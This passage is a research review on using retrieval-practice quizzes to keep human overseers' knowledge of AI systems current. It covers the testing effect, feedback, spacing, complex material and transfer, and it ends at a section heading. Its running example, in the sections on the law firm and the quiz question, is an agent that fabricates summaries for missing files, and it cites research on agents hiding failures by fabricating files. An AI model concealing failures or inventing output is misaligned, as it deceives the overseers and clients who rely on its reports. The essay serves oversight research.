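# Retrieval testing for people who oversee AI systems, and where it fails for experts

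## What overseers need to remember, and what a quiz could do for them

An overseer of an AI system is a person whose job is to check, approve or stop what the system does. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to appoint and train them. One of their examples is a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist also reads the scan, decides whether the tool is right, and overrides it if not.

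The radiologist has to remember some facts that the screen doesn't show, such as the tool's tendency to miss a certain kind of small bleed. People forget facts like that, and the tool may change after they have learned them. One possible remedy is retrieval testing, which means quizzing people to strengthen their memory rather than to grade them. It relies on the testing effect, in which people remember material better later if they have practised recalling it than if they have spent the same time on restudy (reading or watching it again). It is an open question whether regular quizzes on an AI system's behaviour would keep overseers' knowledge current, and how expertise and time pressure would affect the benefit.

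### Understanding as prediction

A person's mental model of a system is what they believe about how it behaves. It need not describe how the system works internally. As Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, people work a refrigerator's controls without knowing its thermodynamic cycle. But they do need to be able to work out how the system would respond to a different input.

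The what-ifs that matter most to an overseer concern errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) has a simple formal version, in which a mental model is a function m: x → {T, F}, and m(x) = T means that the person trusts the AI to solve input x correctly. We can add a second function c, with c(x) = T whenever the AI gets x right. This function depends on the system's policy, the mapping from situations to actions that the system follows in practice. A natural score for the mental model is the share of inputs on which m(x) = c(x). The overseer misses an error when m(x) = T and c(x) = F, and spends time checking sound work when m(x) = F and c(x) = T.

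Such a test has to use inputs that are new to the person. Someone who remembers that the tool missed the bleed on one scan can answer a question about that scan without knowing which other scans the tool might get wrong. Popowski and colleagues therefore tested people on unseen posts. Each of 1,250 participants saw a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea in the way people themselves understand it, and 54 per cent of the time for the other algorithms, where guessing would give 50. The algorithm's complexity hardly mattered. People predicted a large language model's ranking by writing quality quite well, but did little better than chance on a ranking by the proportion of commas.

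Overseers' own reports of whether they understand a system are not very reliable, though they would be much easier to collect than quiz results. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed 107 crowd workers a tool that predicted loan defaults and explained how each fact about a borrower had pushed the prediction up or down. The workers then rated their understanding at 4.75 on a seven-point scale, but on eight questions about what the tool would predict, they got an average of 2.66 right, against 1.86 for random guessing. Explanations may make the problem worse. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied a system that answers questions about images and found that explanations raised people's opinion of its competence regardless of how well it performed.

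Prediction is also an imperfect measure, because people can be right for the wrong reason. In the feed experiment, 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more while holding a belief that matched the real algorithm weakly or not at all. Someone who thinks a feed ranks posts by retweets will do well if it actually ranks them by likes, because posts with many retweets tend to have many likes. Test cases should therefore include some where the popular wrong belief and the right one lead to different answers. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes questions that ask for facts, predictions, and free-text explanations. It warns that multiple choice can overstate understanding in any of them, since people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced.

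### The domain, the specification and the behaviour

Suppose a law firm summarises contracts with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without instructions for each step. A senior lawyer who knows contract law thoroughly approves the summaries. She has also read the agent's specification, which describes its intended behaviour and includes a rule that it must report any file it cannot open. In practice, when a file is missing, the agent writes a plausible summary based on the file's name.

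Her legal knowledge will let her catch a misread clause if she opens the contract, but it gives her no reason to check that the contract exists. The specification misleads her here, because she will take the absence of a warning to mean that every file was there. She doesn't know how the agent actually behaves, including its typical errors, and neither law school nor the manual teaches this.

The example is invented but plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. It also cites a study of experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which is much the same mistake as trusting the specification.

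In the rest of this discussion, a reviewer is someone who checks individual outputs. An expert reviewer, like the lawyer, also has long experience in the domain of the work, though perhaps very little with the AI system. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the oversight role typically goes either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people trained to detect AI failures.

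Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe an engineer who has both kinds of knowledge. An AI system raises an alarm about a manufacturing process. The engineer knows that the system reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise, and that in winter this pattern usually means somebody opened a window, so she correctly dismisses the alarm. If she had known only about windows, she could not have connected them with the alarm. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave testing it to others.

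In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French and let them decide, sentence by sentence, whether to accept the English or give up points for a professional retranslation. Here, French is domain knowledge, and knowing where the translator fails is knowledge of the system. Participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at deciding over 16 questions. Those with basic French did not, and tended to request more retranslations than they needed. Domain knowledge therefore seems to help people learn a system's faults, but it helped mostly with faults visible on the surface, such as incomplete sentences. The system was also worse on sports than on science, and errors tied to the topic remained the hardest to detect. Each language group had only 13 to 18 people,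 so these results are suggestive at best.

Ordinary experience with a system does not reliably fill the gap either. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they do not, and that they fail to learn its strengths and weaknesses. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people using a language model's right and wrong answers to infer where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the cases people chose to give them. Our lawyer could make the same kind of error if she watched the agent untangle a difficult indemnity clause and concluded that it must be able to count the files in a folder.

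### Forgetting and staleness

If she does find out about the invented summaries, her mental model will be right on this point, but it can go wrong again in two ways.

She can forget. The agent stays the same, but missing files are rare, nothing reminds her of them, and by spring she no longer thinks to check. Her knowledge can also go stale. She remembers what she learned, but the supplier has changed the agent, which now reports missing files properly and has started to merge contracts with similar names. A change that alters a system's behaviour, including where it makes errors, is a model update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor has no guarantee that the newer one is better.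 Hatherley adds that the same problem can arise without any time passing, when two hospitals run the same system but update their copies separately. A doctor who moves between them then has knowledge that is correct for one copy and false for the other.

Forgetting and outdated knowledge both lead to wrong predictions, but they need very different remedies. Recall practice can counter forgetting, but people can't learn from it what an update changed, and if nobody has revised the answer key, they will be practising an obsolete answer. Someone first has to run the new version and find out what it does. How easily people then replace the old answer needs separate experiments. Overseers' wrong answers often make it possible to distinguish the two problems. An overseer who confidently describes the previous version's behaviour is probably out of date, while one whose answer fits no version has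 probably forgotten or never knew.

Domain knowledge can fade too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears away the skills it depends on, because people who mostly approve work get less practice at doing it. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Their position paper collects evidence from other settings. If they are right, a quiz about the agent would not address this loss.

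### One question, two uses

Here is a question the law firm might send to its reviewers:

> A client's folder lists twelve contracts, but someone has deleted the ninth file. You ask the agent to summarise all twelve. What do you get back?

The correct answer, which the firm knows from having tried it, is twelve summaries, one of them made up.

One use of the question is to strengthen memory. The lawyer learned about this fault in January, and to answer the question in March she has to work to recall it. If the testing effect holds for this sort of material, that effort makes her more likely to think of the fault in June, when she receives a summary of a contract that doesn't exist. She has to answer the question herself, because a colleague's answers won't strengthen her memory.

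The other use of a quiz is to find out what reviewers don't know. Suppose seven of ten reviewers answer that the agent will report the missing file. The firm has learned that they know the agent's specification but not how it behaves. It can circulate a warning, hold a short training session, or add an automatic check that counts the files. These fixes would help even if answering the question did nothing for anyone's memory. Testing a sample of reviewers might be enough, but somebody has to read the answers and act on them.

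If a firm introduced quizzes and its reviewers then caught more errors, either process could be responsible, so another firm that copied the quizzes without the repairs might see no improvement.

Diagnosis also depends on who sees the results, because a quiz can inform the organiser but leave overseers as confident as before if they don't learn how they did. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, crowd workers' ratings of how well they understood the tool barely changed after they answered the prediction questions (from 4.61 to 4.63). The ratings fell to 3.64 only once the workers saw how many answers they had got wrong.

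Overseers can also be tested without knowing it. One measure Mitchell and colleagues list is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Those who miss them would get a break, a change of duties or retraining. This is closer to the real job than any quiz, because it tests whether people notice an error and not only whether they can describe it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the data in performance reviews, as they could with quiz scores.

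Most people associate tests with grading, which can be combined with learning. American specialty boards used to examine physicians every six to ten years to decide whether they kept their certification. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) explains that all 24 boards have since announced a move towards more frequent, lower-stakes tests, partly so that physicians learn from them.

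### How to isolate the effect of recall

The review by Fraundorf and colleagues also describes the standard experiment on the testing effect. Everyone studies the same material, and the experimenter then randomly assigns each person either to study it again or to spend the same amount of time taking a test on it. After a delay, called the retention interval, both groups take the same final test. The delay is essential because the restudy group tends to do better when the final test follows immediately. Some experiments add a third group that studies once and does nothing more until the final test.

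Comparing the practice-test group with that third group alone is misleading. Let S be the average final score of people who only studied once, R the score of those who restudied, and T the score of those who took the practice test. People who take a practice test recall the material and also see it again, in the questions and in any feedback, so T − S includes the benefit of both. If T − S is large, quizzes beat doing nothing, but a second reading might have helped just as much. R − S measures the benefit of a second reading. Only T − R, with the time held equal, isolates what recall adds.

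If the realistic alternative to a quiz is that reviewers never look at the material again, T − S is the right measure for a firm. But a large T − S doesn't prove that quizzes are better than a well-timed reminder, which would be easier to write and less unpleasant to receive.

A direct trial would teach a few hundred overseers how a system behaves. For some months, half of them would predict its behaviour in short quizzes with feedback, while the other half would read the same cases, with the outcomes, for the same number of minutes. Everyone would then take a test on new cases, ideally with real outputs to approve or reject. One version of the trial would keep the system fixed, to measure forgetting, and another would update it halfway through. No published study appears to have done this, or even simply compared quizzing with rereading for overseers of an AI system over weeks or months.

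Each kind of indirect evidence has a different limitation. Laboratory experiments comparing recall with rereading measure T − R properly, but on other material. Findings on replacing old knowledge and on time pressure also have to be extrapolated from other tasks. User studies that teach and test people on an AI's policy use the right material but don't compare quizzes with rereading over months. Trials with practising physicians follow real experts in real jobs, but those experts have to remember medicine. Observational studies of software teams and of pilots who supervise automation come closest to an overseer's daily work, but without random assignment they provide little evidence about what a quiz would have changed.

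## Laboratory experiments comparing recall with rereading

The best-known experiment on what recall adds to learning is the first of two in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006). In it, 120 students read two short texts, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then reread one text for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down whatever they could remember of the other, without feedback. Later they wrote down what they could remember of both texts, 40 students after five minutes, 40 after two days and 40 after a week. Their score was the share of each text's 30 ideas that they reproduced.

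In the second experiment, 180 students had four periods to learn one text. One group read it in all four periods, another read it in the first three and recalled it in the fourth, and the last group read it in the first and recalled it in the other three. Half of each group took the final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

| What students did with the text | Recalled after 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
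|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| First experiment: read once, recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Second experiment: read in four periods | 83% | – | 40% |
| Second experiment: read in three, recalled in one | 78% | – | 56% |
| Second experiment: read in one, recalled in three | 71% | – | 61% |

After five minutes, students who had read the text more remembered more of it. Within two days, they remembered less. After a week, students who had recalled the text three times remembered about 50% more than those who had only read it, although they had read it 3.4 times on average, compared with 14.2 times for the reading-only group.

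In the second experiment, the group that recalled three times spent 35 minutes on the task and the readers spent 20, because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period five. This difference probably explains little of the result, since students had run out of things to write by the end of each recall period, and the same reversal appeared in the first experiment, where both activities lasted seven minutes.

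Before the final test, the students in the second experiment also rated how well they would remember the text in a week. Those who had only read it were the most confident (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 for those who had recalled it three times), but they remembered the least. A firm could easily pick the wrong training method if it compared methods by testing its reviewers at the end of the training day or by asking them how much they expected to retain.

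### How large the benefit is

Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined 159 such comparisons from 61 studies. In all of them the control group restudied for as long as the other group spent on the test, so they estimate T − R, the part of the benefit that comes from recall. Because the studies used different final tests, Rowland expressed each difference in standard deviations:

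g = J × (M_T − M_R) / s

The effect size is g = J(M_T − M_R)/s, where M_T and M_R are the average final scores after testing and after restudy, s is the standard deviation of individual scores, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. The average g was 0.50, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.58.

Suppose that people who reread average 60 per cent on a final test, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that about two thirds of them score between 40 and 80. An effect of half a standard deviation would raise the average to 70 for people who practised recall. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised recall would do better than 69 per cent of those who reread. The two groups would still overlap a lot, and a randomly chosen person who practised recall would outscore a randomly chosen person who reread only about 64 per cent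 of the time. We can't convert the effect size into a number of AI errors caught, because that also depends on how often a reviewer's decision depends on a remembered fact.

The benefit was larger when the final test came at least a day after practice (g = 0.69) than when it came sooner (g = 0.41). However, only 56 of the 159 comparisons involved a delay of a day or more, and an overseer may need to remember a fault for months. A few experiments do last that long. The review *Retrieval-based learning* (Karpicke, 2025) cites one in which recalling history facts still helped middle-school students nine months later.

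Results also varied widely around the average, and restudy beat testing in 18 per cent of the comparisons. Published studies found a bigger effect (0.58) than unpublished ones (0.25). Differences in method, rather than a failure to publish disappointing results, may explain this gap, because most of the unpublished studies gave no feedback and people in them tended to recall less during practice. When Rowland kept only studies that gave feedback or in which people recalled more than 75 per cent during practice, the gap nearly vanished (0.66 against 0.60), though only 13 unpublished results remained.

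*Rethinking the Use of Tests* (Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan, 2017) covers a wider range of studies. Its 282 effect sizes include some from classroom studies and some from comparisons with control groups that never saw the material again. Practice tests beat restudy and every other comparison condition. Weinstein notes in a summary, *New Meta-analysis of 217 Retrieval Practice Studies*, that the advantage was much greater over doing nothing or an unrelated task than over restudy. One would expect this difference if part of the benefit of a quiz comes from seeing the material again.

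Classrooms are more like workplaces than laboratories are, but researchers have less control there over what people do between tests. Adesope and colleagues describe an older meta-analysis of 35 classroom studies, by Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik, in which classes that took frequent tests outperformed classes that took few or none by only 0.23 standard deviations. Karpicke cites newer meta-analyses, including some of classroom research, as further support for recall practice, and considers it "beyond dispute" that re-exposure alone can't explain the benefit. That seems right for students learning fixed material, but overseers are rarely students, and an AI system's behaviour is a different kind of material.

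### Why recalling something helps

Researchers agree much more about the effect than about its cause, and the competing explanations imply different quiz designs.

Perhaps the most intuitive explanation is that effort strengthens memory. In Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's theory, a memory has a storage strength, which is how well someone has learned it, and a retrieval strength, which is how easily they can currently recall it. Successfully recalling something that has become hard to recall adds the most storage strength, so the theory predicts that harder quizzes teach more, provided people can still find the answer. The data mostly fit this prediction. Among studies with feedback or high success during practice, Rowland found a benefit of 0.81 for recall without cues, 0.72 for recall with a cue, and 0.36 for recognising the right answer. Karpicke objects that the theory redescribes the finding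 without explaining how effort strengthens memory.

Another explanation is that recall helps because it resembles how people will later use what they learned. If this were the whole explanation, the benefit should be largest when the practice test and the final test have the same format. Rowland found that it was not (0.46 for matching formats and 0.58 for different ones, a difference that could be chance).

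But "format" there means recall or recognition, and what people do with the knowledge may matter more. In an experiment by Johnson and Mayer that Rowland describes, people watched a presentation on lightning. Some then practised explaining how lightning works, while others practised answering questions that required them to apply the explanation. A week later, each group did better than the other on the kind of question it had practised. Matching practice to use in this way is probably more relevant for an overseer than matching format, because an overseer has to predict what a system will do and seldom has to recite its faults.

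People may also learn from prediction error, the gap between the answer they expected and the one they see. If so, a wrong guess can help by making the right answer surprising, but only if the right answer follows. In experiments consistent with this idea, people who had to guess which word went with "tide" before they saw the pair "tide – beach" learned it better than people who only studied the pair, although their guesses were almost certain to be wrong. Karpicke reports a large increase in research on such benefits in recent years, and classes them as indirect because the failed attempt improves the study that follows it. Prediction error can't easily explain the result with the sea otters, because those students never saw the text again, but it does fit an exercise in which an overseer predicts an agent's output and then looks at the real one.

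Karpicke favours a different explanation. When people recall something, they think back to the occasion on which they learned it, and the memory also takes on features of the present occasion. Those added features give them more ways to reach the memory later. If so, people should benefit more from thinking back to that first occasion than from just producing the right answer. Karpicke and Zaromb tested this by having people study a list of words and then complete fragments such as "heart – l_v_". One group wrote the first word that came to mind, and another thought back to the list. Both completed about 75 per cent of the fragments, but the group that thought back did better on the final test. Likewise, a reviewer who works out a quiz answer from general knowledge of software might gain less than one who remembers watching the agent fail.

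### When a quiz loses to rereading

A quiz won't necessarily beat rereading, particularly if people can't answer it. In *Why tests appear to prevent forgetting*, Kornell, Bjork and Garcia (2011) proposed a bifurcation model, in which a test without feedback makes the items people recall much stronger and leaves the rest as they were, while rereading strengthens everything a little.

In this example with invented numbers, a reviewer has learned 20 facts about an AI agent, one at each memory strength from 1 to 20. She can recall any fact with a strength of at least 9. Rereading adds 2 points to every fact. Recalling a fact adds 8 points, and failing to recall it adds nothing. Over the next month, every fact loses 6 points.

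If she takes a quiz, she recalls the 12 facts with strengths from 9 to 20. If she rereads instead, the facts with strengths of 7 and 8 also reach the threshold, so she knows 14 by the end of that day. A month after rereading, she knows only the 8 facts that started at 13 or higher (13 + 2 − 6 = 9). A month after the quiz, she still knows all 12 facts she recalled, because even the weakest has 9 + 8 − 6 = 11 points. As in the experiments, rereading gives the better result at first and the quiz gives the better result later, even though every fact fades at the same rate.

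If the questions are so vague that only the six strongest facts come to mind, she will know those six a month later, whereas rereading would have left her with eight. The quiz works as well as rereading if she can answer eight of the 20 questions, or 40 per cent.

More generally, let p be the success rate in the quiz, k the share of facts recalled in the quiz that people still remember at the final test, and R the share of all facts that they remember at the final test if they reread instead. If people remember none of the facts they missed in the quiz, the quiz leads to better final recall than rereading when pk > R, or p > R/k. In the example, k = 1 and R = 0.4.

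In the first experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students recalled about 70 per cent of a text during practice and 56 per cent a week later, so k was roughly 0.8. Those who reread the text remembered 42 per cent. That puts the break-even point at 0.42/0.8, or a little over half, assuming k would be the same for a harder test. Rowland found a similar pattern across studies without feedback. The benefit was 0.56 when people recalled more than 75 per cent during practice, 0.29 when they recalled between 51 and 75 per cent, and only 0.03 when they recalled half or less. The break-even point varies, though. If people remember less of what they reread, because the delay is longer or the material harder, R falls and a quiz can be better than rereading even with a lower success rate.

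The model is probably too simple in assuming that recalled and reread items fade equally fast, because Karpicke cites experiments that contradict this. In one set, Carpenter and colleagues tested people at delays from five minutes to 42 days and found that recall practice changed the rate of forgetting. The model also assumes that recall adds extra strength but doesn't explain why, which the theories above try to do.

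### Feedback

The simplest way to keep a hard quiz from doing worse than rereading is to show people the correct answers. If the reviewer sees the answer to each question she missed, and this adds the same 2 points as rereading, the vague quiz matches rereading at eight facts.

In the studies Rowland combined, the benefit was 0.73 with feedback and 0.39 without. Feedback also seems to change how difficult practice should be. Among studies that gave it, the benefit was largest (0.99) when people got half or fewer of the practice questions right, and smallest (0.40) when they got more than 75 per cent right. Rowland advises caution because few studies reported the necessary data, but the result makes sense if effort helps and feedback makes up for failed attempts.

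Feedback in this analysis means seeing the original material again. Someone who is told only that an answer was wrong has nothing to relearn unless they look up the correct one. Being told may still make them less sure of themselves, as it did the crowd workers in Chromik and colleagues' loan study when they saw how many of their predictions were wrong. But an overseer who knows only that her prediction was wrong doesn't yet know what the agent does.

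The evidence is less clear on whether people need feedback on answers they got right. Adesope and colleagues cite studies in which this feedback wasted time when people were already confident, and another in which it helped, especially with correct answers that people had been unsure about. Rowland left out research on "hypercorrection", the tendency of people to correct confident errors more readily than hesitant ones once they see the right answer. This tendency is encouraging for overseers who are confident in a mistaken belief about a system, but they still need someone to give them the right answer.

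Feedback matters even more with multiple-choice questions, because people can remember a wrong option they picked. Karpicke describes experiments in which showing people the correct answers roughly halved how often they gave wrong options on a later test, from 20 to 10 per cent in one case. With feedback, there may be little reason to avoid multiple choice. Across four experiments by Smith and Karpicke, short-answer questions had an advantage of just 0.07 standard deviations. Letting people look up answers during the quiz is riskier. In a comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, students forgot more over a week after an open-book quiz than after a closed-book one.

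### Repetition and spacing

Extra tests help less than the first. In the second experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, replacing the fourth reading with a recall period raised recall after a week from 40 to 56 per cent. Replacing two more readings with recall raised it to 61 per cent, but this further increase could have been due to chance. Rowland found no relation between the number of practice tests and the size of the benefit, but the control groups in studies with several tests also restudied several times, which may have hidden a relation. An experiment by Pyc and Rawson, which Rowland cites, found that each further successful recall helped, but by less each time.

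Quizzes can be combined with reading. In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had students learn lists of words. Students did better on a test a week later after repeated testing than after repeated study, but they did best after alternating between the two.

Repeated recall helps more when the repetitions are spaced out. In a vocabulary experiment that Karpicke describes, students who had recalled each word once gained nothing from recalling it three more times in immediate succession. Spaced repetitions did help, and a meta-analysis by Latimier and colleagues puts the advantage of spaced over massed recall at 0.74 standard deviations. But people forget between spaced attempts and so fail more questions, which is another reason to give feedback.

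The same meta-analysis found almost no difference (0.03) between equal intervals and the expanding intervals that many people recommend, with the first repetition soon and later ones further apart. The idea behind expanding intervals is to keep the success rate high while the effort grows. In one of the longer experiments, Kang and colleagues held three review sessions with feedback, either 2, 6 and 19 days apart or 9 days apart each time. On a test 56 days after the last session, people on the expanding schedule scored 3 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. A firm that wants to quiz its reviewers could therefore use whatever regular interval is convenient, at least for facts that stay the same.

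A testing program should be wary of stopping as soon as everyone gets the answers right. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, argue that practice which lifts memories only just above the threshold for recall improves scores on a test soon afterwards but doesn't produce lasting memories. If two reviewers both answer correctly in January, one easily and the other barely, only the first may still know the answer in March.

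## Laboratory experiments on complex material and prior knowledge

Experiments with word lists and texts about sea otters leave out two things that could each weaken the testing effect for overseers. An AI agent's behavior often depends on several conditions at once, and a senior lawyer who checks its work brings decades of knowledge that the students in those experiments didn't have.

Researchers who worry about complex material often describe complexity as element interactivity, meaning how many parts a learner has to hold in mind together to understand something. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, contrast learning the foreign word for "cat" with solving 2x + 5 = 3. The word is a single element because a learner can memorise it without thinking about other words. The equation has a dozen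 or more elements for a beginner, since each number and sign matters only in relation to the others. It may have just one for an expert, who recognises the equation and its solution as one familiar thing. Material can also be difficult without having high element interactivity. A long vocabulary list may be harder to learn than an equation, but the learner can take it one word at a time.

Facts about an AI system can be of either sort. "The agent can't read handwriting" is like a vocabulary item. A more complex example is an agent that reports a missing file if the folder has an index, but invents a summary if there is no index or the index is a scanned image. To predict what this agent will do, a reviewer has to consider the file, the index and the index's format together.

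### The dispute over complex material

In 2015, Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued that the testing effect shrinks as element interactivity rises, and may disappear. Some of their evidence came from experiments from 1914 and 1917, in which the advantage of reciting over reading was largest for nonsense syllables, smaller for lists of words, and smallest for verse or prose. Van Gog and Sweller reasoned that recalling a list helps people form links between its items, whereas a coherent explanation already contains the links. Rereading may also be more useful with complex material, because people can use the second reading to work out how the parts fit together.

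The newer evidence came mostly from studies of worked examples, which are problems presented with their solutions. In *High element interactivity information during problem solving may lead to failure*, Leahy, Hanham and Sweller taught children aged eight and nine to use a bus timetable. Some children only studied worked examples, while others alternated between studying an example and solving a problem. In the first two experiments, the children took a test immediately afterwards, and those who had only studied examples did better. In the third, the test came a week later, when the benefit of recall usually appears, but neither group was clearly ahead.

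In *Testing After Worked Example Study Does Not Enhance Delayed Problem-Solving Performance*, Van Gog, Kester and colleagues (2015) found no benefit from testing in four further experiments, the first two with 120 and 124 participants. University students learned to find faults in electrical circuits in three of them, and vocational students learned to calculate probabilities in the fourth. In *Cognitive load theory, element interactivity, and the testing and reverse testing effects*, Hanham, Leahy and Sweller taught students to write particular types of text in six experiments. Chen and colleagues report that testing in these six experiments helped with the simpler material, but made no difference or did harm with the more complex material.

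These results matter for overseers because a case shown with the agent's output is a kind of worked example, and hiding the output turns it into a problem to solve. A firm deciding whether to send its reviewers solved cases or quiz them on unsolved ones would face much the same choice as the teachers of the bus timetable.

Karpicke and Aue rejected the argument, objecting that van Gog and Sweller had no measure of element interactivity and had rated it inconsistently. Van Gog and Sweller had rated filling in single missing words as high, but writing down a whole text from memory, which requires some grasp of how its ideas connect, as low. Karpicke and Aue scored the texts by how much the ideas in different sentences overlapped, and several texts that had produced a testing effect scored as high as those that hadn't. They also pointed out that none of the worked-example experiments they examined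 had varied only complexity. They suspected that timing was responsible instead, because people solved each problem just after seeing a similar one solved and so had little to recall.

One pair of experiments came close to varying complexity alone. De Jonge and colleagues had students read about black holes for 15 minutes, one sentence at a time, and then spend another 15 minutes either rereading or filling in missing words. The fill-in test gave no clear advantage a week later when the sentences were in their normal order, but it slowed forgetting when they were in random order and readers had to take each one alone. However, Chan had also compared intact texts with scrambled ones, and found that recall practice helped with both a day later. Chan's practice questions required students to relate several ideas, which filling in a word does not. The kind of question seems likely to matter more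 than the complexity of the text.

In a milder reply, Katherine Rawson noted that the disputed effects were small but mostly positive, and that the experiments had too few people to detect them reliably. A week after the timetable lesson, the children who had solved problems were 0.20 standard deviations ahead, but an experiment of that size had about an 8 per cent chance of detecting such a difference. The combined estimate from the worked-example experiments was 0.19. Karpicke and Aue calculated that the data fitted a small benefit about four times as well as no benefit. For text, Rawson could cite Rowland's averages, which were 0.58 for prose, 0.59 for word pairs and 0.39 for word lists. If the effect shrank steadily as material became more complex, prose should have had the lowest average.

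Results vary widely between individual studies of problem solving, though. In an earlier circuit experiment, people who had only studied examples scored 0.66 standard deviations higher after a week. In a study by Darabi and colleagues, engineering students learned to diagnose malfunctions in a simulated distillation plant. On a test with new problems several days later, those who had practised on four problems scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than those who had studied four worked examples. The task is closer to an overseer's work than most, but this is a single study.

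More recent evidence favours the critics. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues in which testing helped with complex problem solving and conceptual knowledge. It covers classroom studies, where the comparison group often takes no quizzes, so some of the benefit may come from seeing the material again. *Cognitive load theory, resource depletion and the delayed testing effect* tested people immediately and after a week, using a fairly simple text in one experiment and a more complex "puzzle poem" in another. With both texts, the delay determined whether people did better after only studying or after studying and taking a test. This weakens the evidence from the first two timetable experiments, which tested the children immediately.

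When people learn a type of problem from worked examples, replacing some of the examples with problems to solve straight afterwards seems to add little. The broader claim, that recall stops helping once material is complex, has not held up. Van Gog and Sweller acknowledged that feedback might have changed the results. A quiz for overseers would normally give feedback and would come days or weeks after the lesson, so it could well do better than the timetable exercise, but a firm shouldn't count on the gain of half a standard deviation typical of simpler material.

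### From ten cases to an eleventh

Even where recall helps, it may help only with the questions people have practised. Glaser and Richter (2023) point out that in most experiments the final test covers exactly the content people practised. A reviewer who has answered questions about ten contract folders will have to review an eleventh at work. Using practised knowledge on new questions or cases is called transfer.

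Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined 192 measurements of transfer from 122 experiments with more than 10,000 people, nearly all of them young adults. Every comparison group saw the material again without a test, usually by restudying it. On new questions, people who had practised recall scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). The benefit carried over best to a different test format, to questions that involved applying the material or drawing inferences from it, to medical diagnosis, and to related word cues. It carried over worst to questions that swapped the cue and the answer, to material that people had read but not practised, and to problems taught through worked examples.

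Three conditions made transfer more likely. One was that the new question had the same answer as a practised one. Another was that practice went beyond a bare answer, for example through feedback with an explanation. People also transferred more when they had done well on the practice test. In simplified form, the expected benefit on a new question is

d = b₀ + b₁ × (same answer) + b₂ × (elaborated practice) + b₃ × (practice score)

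where the b's are estimated from the studies. When Pan and Rickard corrected for the possibility that disappointing results had gone unpublished, the effects of the three conditions barely changed, but b₀ fell a lot, often to the point where the model predicted no benefit without any of them. An average of 0.40 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular quiz.

Suppose each of the ten practice folders had a missing file, and the right answer was always that the agent would make up a summary. If the eleventh folder is a property deal with a missing lease, the reviewer has to apply the same rule and reach the same answer. Transfer is likely in this case, especially if she did well on the quiz and the feedback explained why the agent makes up summaries.

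The eleventh folder might instead contain two contracts with similar names, which the agent merges. She read about this fault in the same training notes, but none of the ten questions covered it. Practising recall of one fault probably does little for her memory of another. Fraundorf and colleagues cite some studies in which recalling part of a text also helped people remember related facts, but other studies didn't find this benefit. A firm that can quiz people on only some of an agent's faults should choose the most dangerous ones and find another way to keep the rest in mind.

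The eleventh case might instead combine conditions that she practised separately. Tran and colleagues studied something similar in four experiments. People learned several statements, either practised recalling them or reread them, and then answered questions that required combining them. Recall practice improved memory for the statements in one experiment, but it didn't improve the inferences in any of the four. A reviewer could likewise learn to recite what the agent does with a missing file, with an index and with a scanned image, and still not work out what it does with all three together. Questions that present whole cases seem safer than questions about one condition at a time.

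The direction of the questions is also a problem. A quiz that describes a folder and asks what the agent will produce goes from cause to output, but at work the reviewer sees a fluent summary and has to think of the missing file. Pan and Rickard found that transfer was among the weakest when cue and answer changed places. Such transfer is still possible. In a neuroscience course that Fraundorf and colleagues describe, students who had practised filling one blank in a statement did better on an exam that left out a different part of it. But it would be easy to include some questions that show a summary and ask what the reviewer should check before she approves it.

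Some people who use recall practice outside the laboratory expect less transfer than the meta-analysis found. Andy Matuschak, who has worked for years on texts with built-in memory prompts, gives his "coarse impression" from April 2024 in *Retrieval practice and transfer learning* that knowledge reinforced this way is brittle and doesn't transfer very well. This is one person's observation, without a comparison group, but it fits the finding that practice on short, fixed questions gives little benefit elsewhere.

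### Whether prior knowledge changes the benefit

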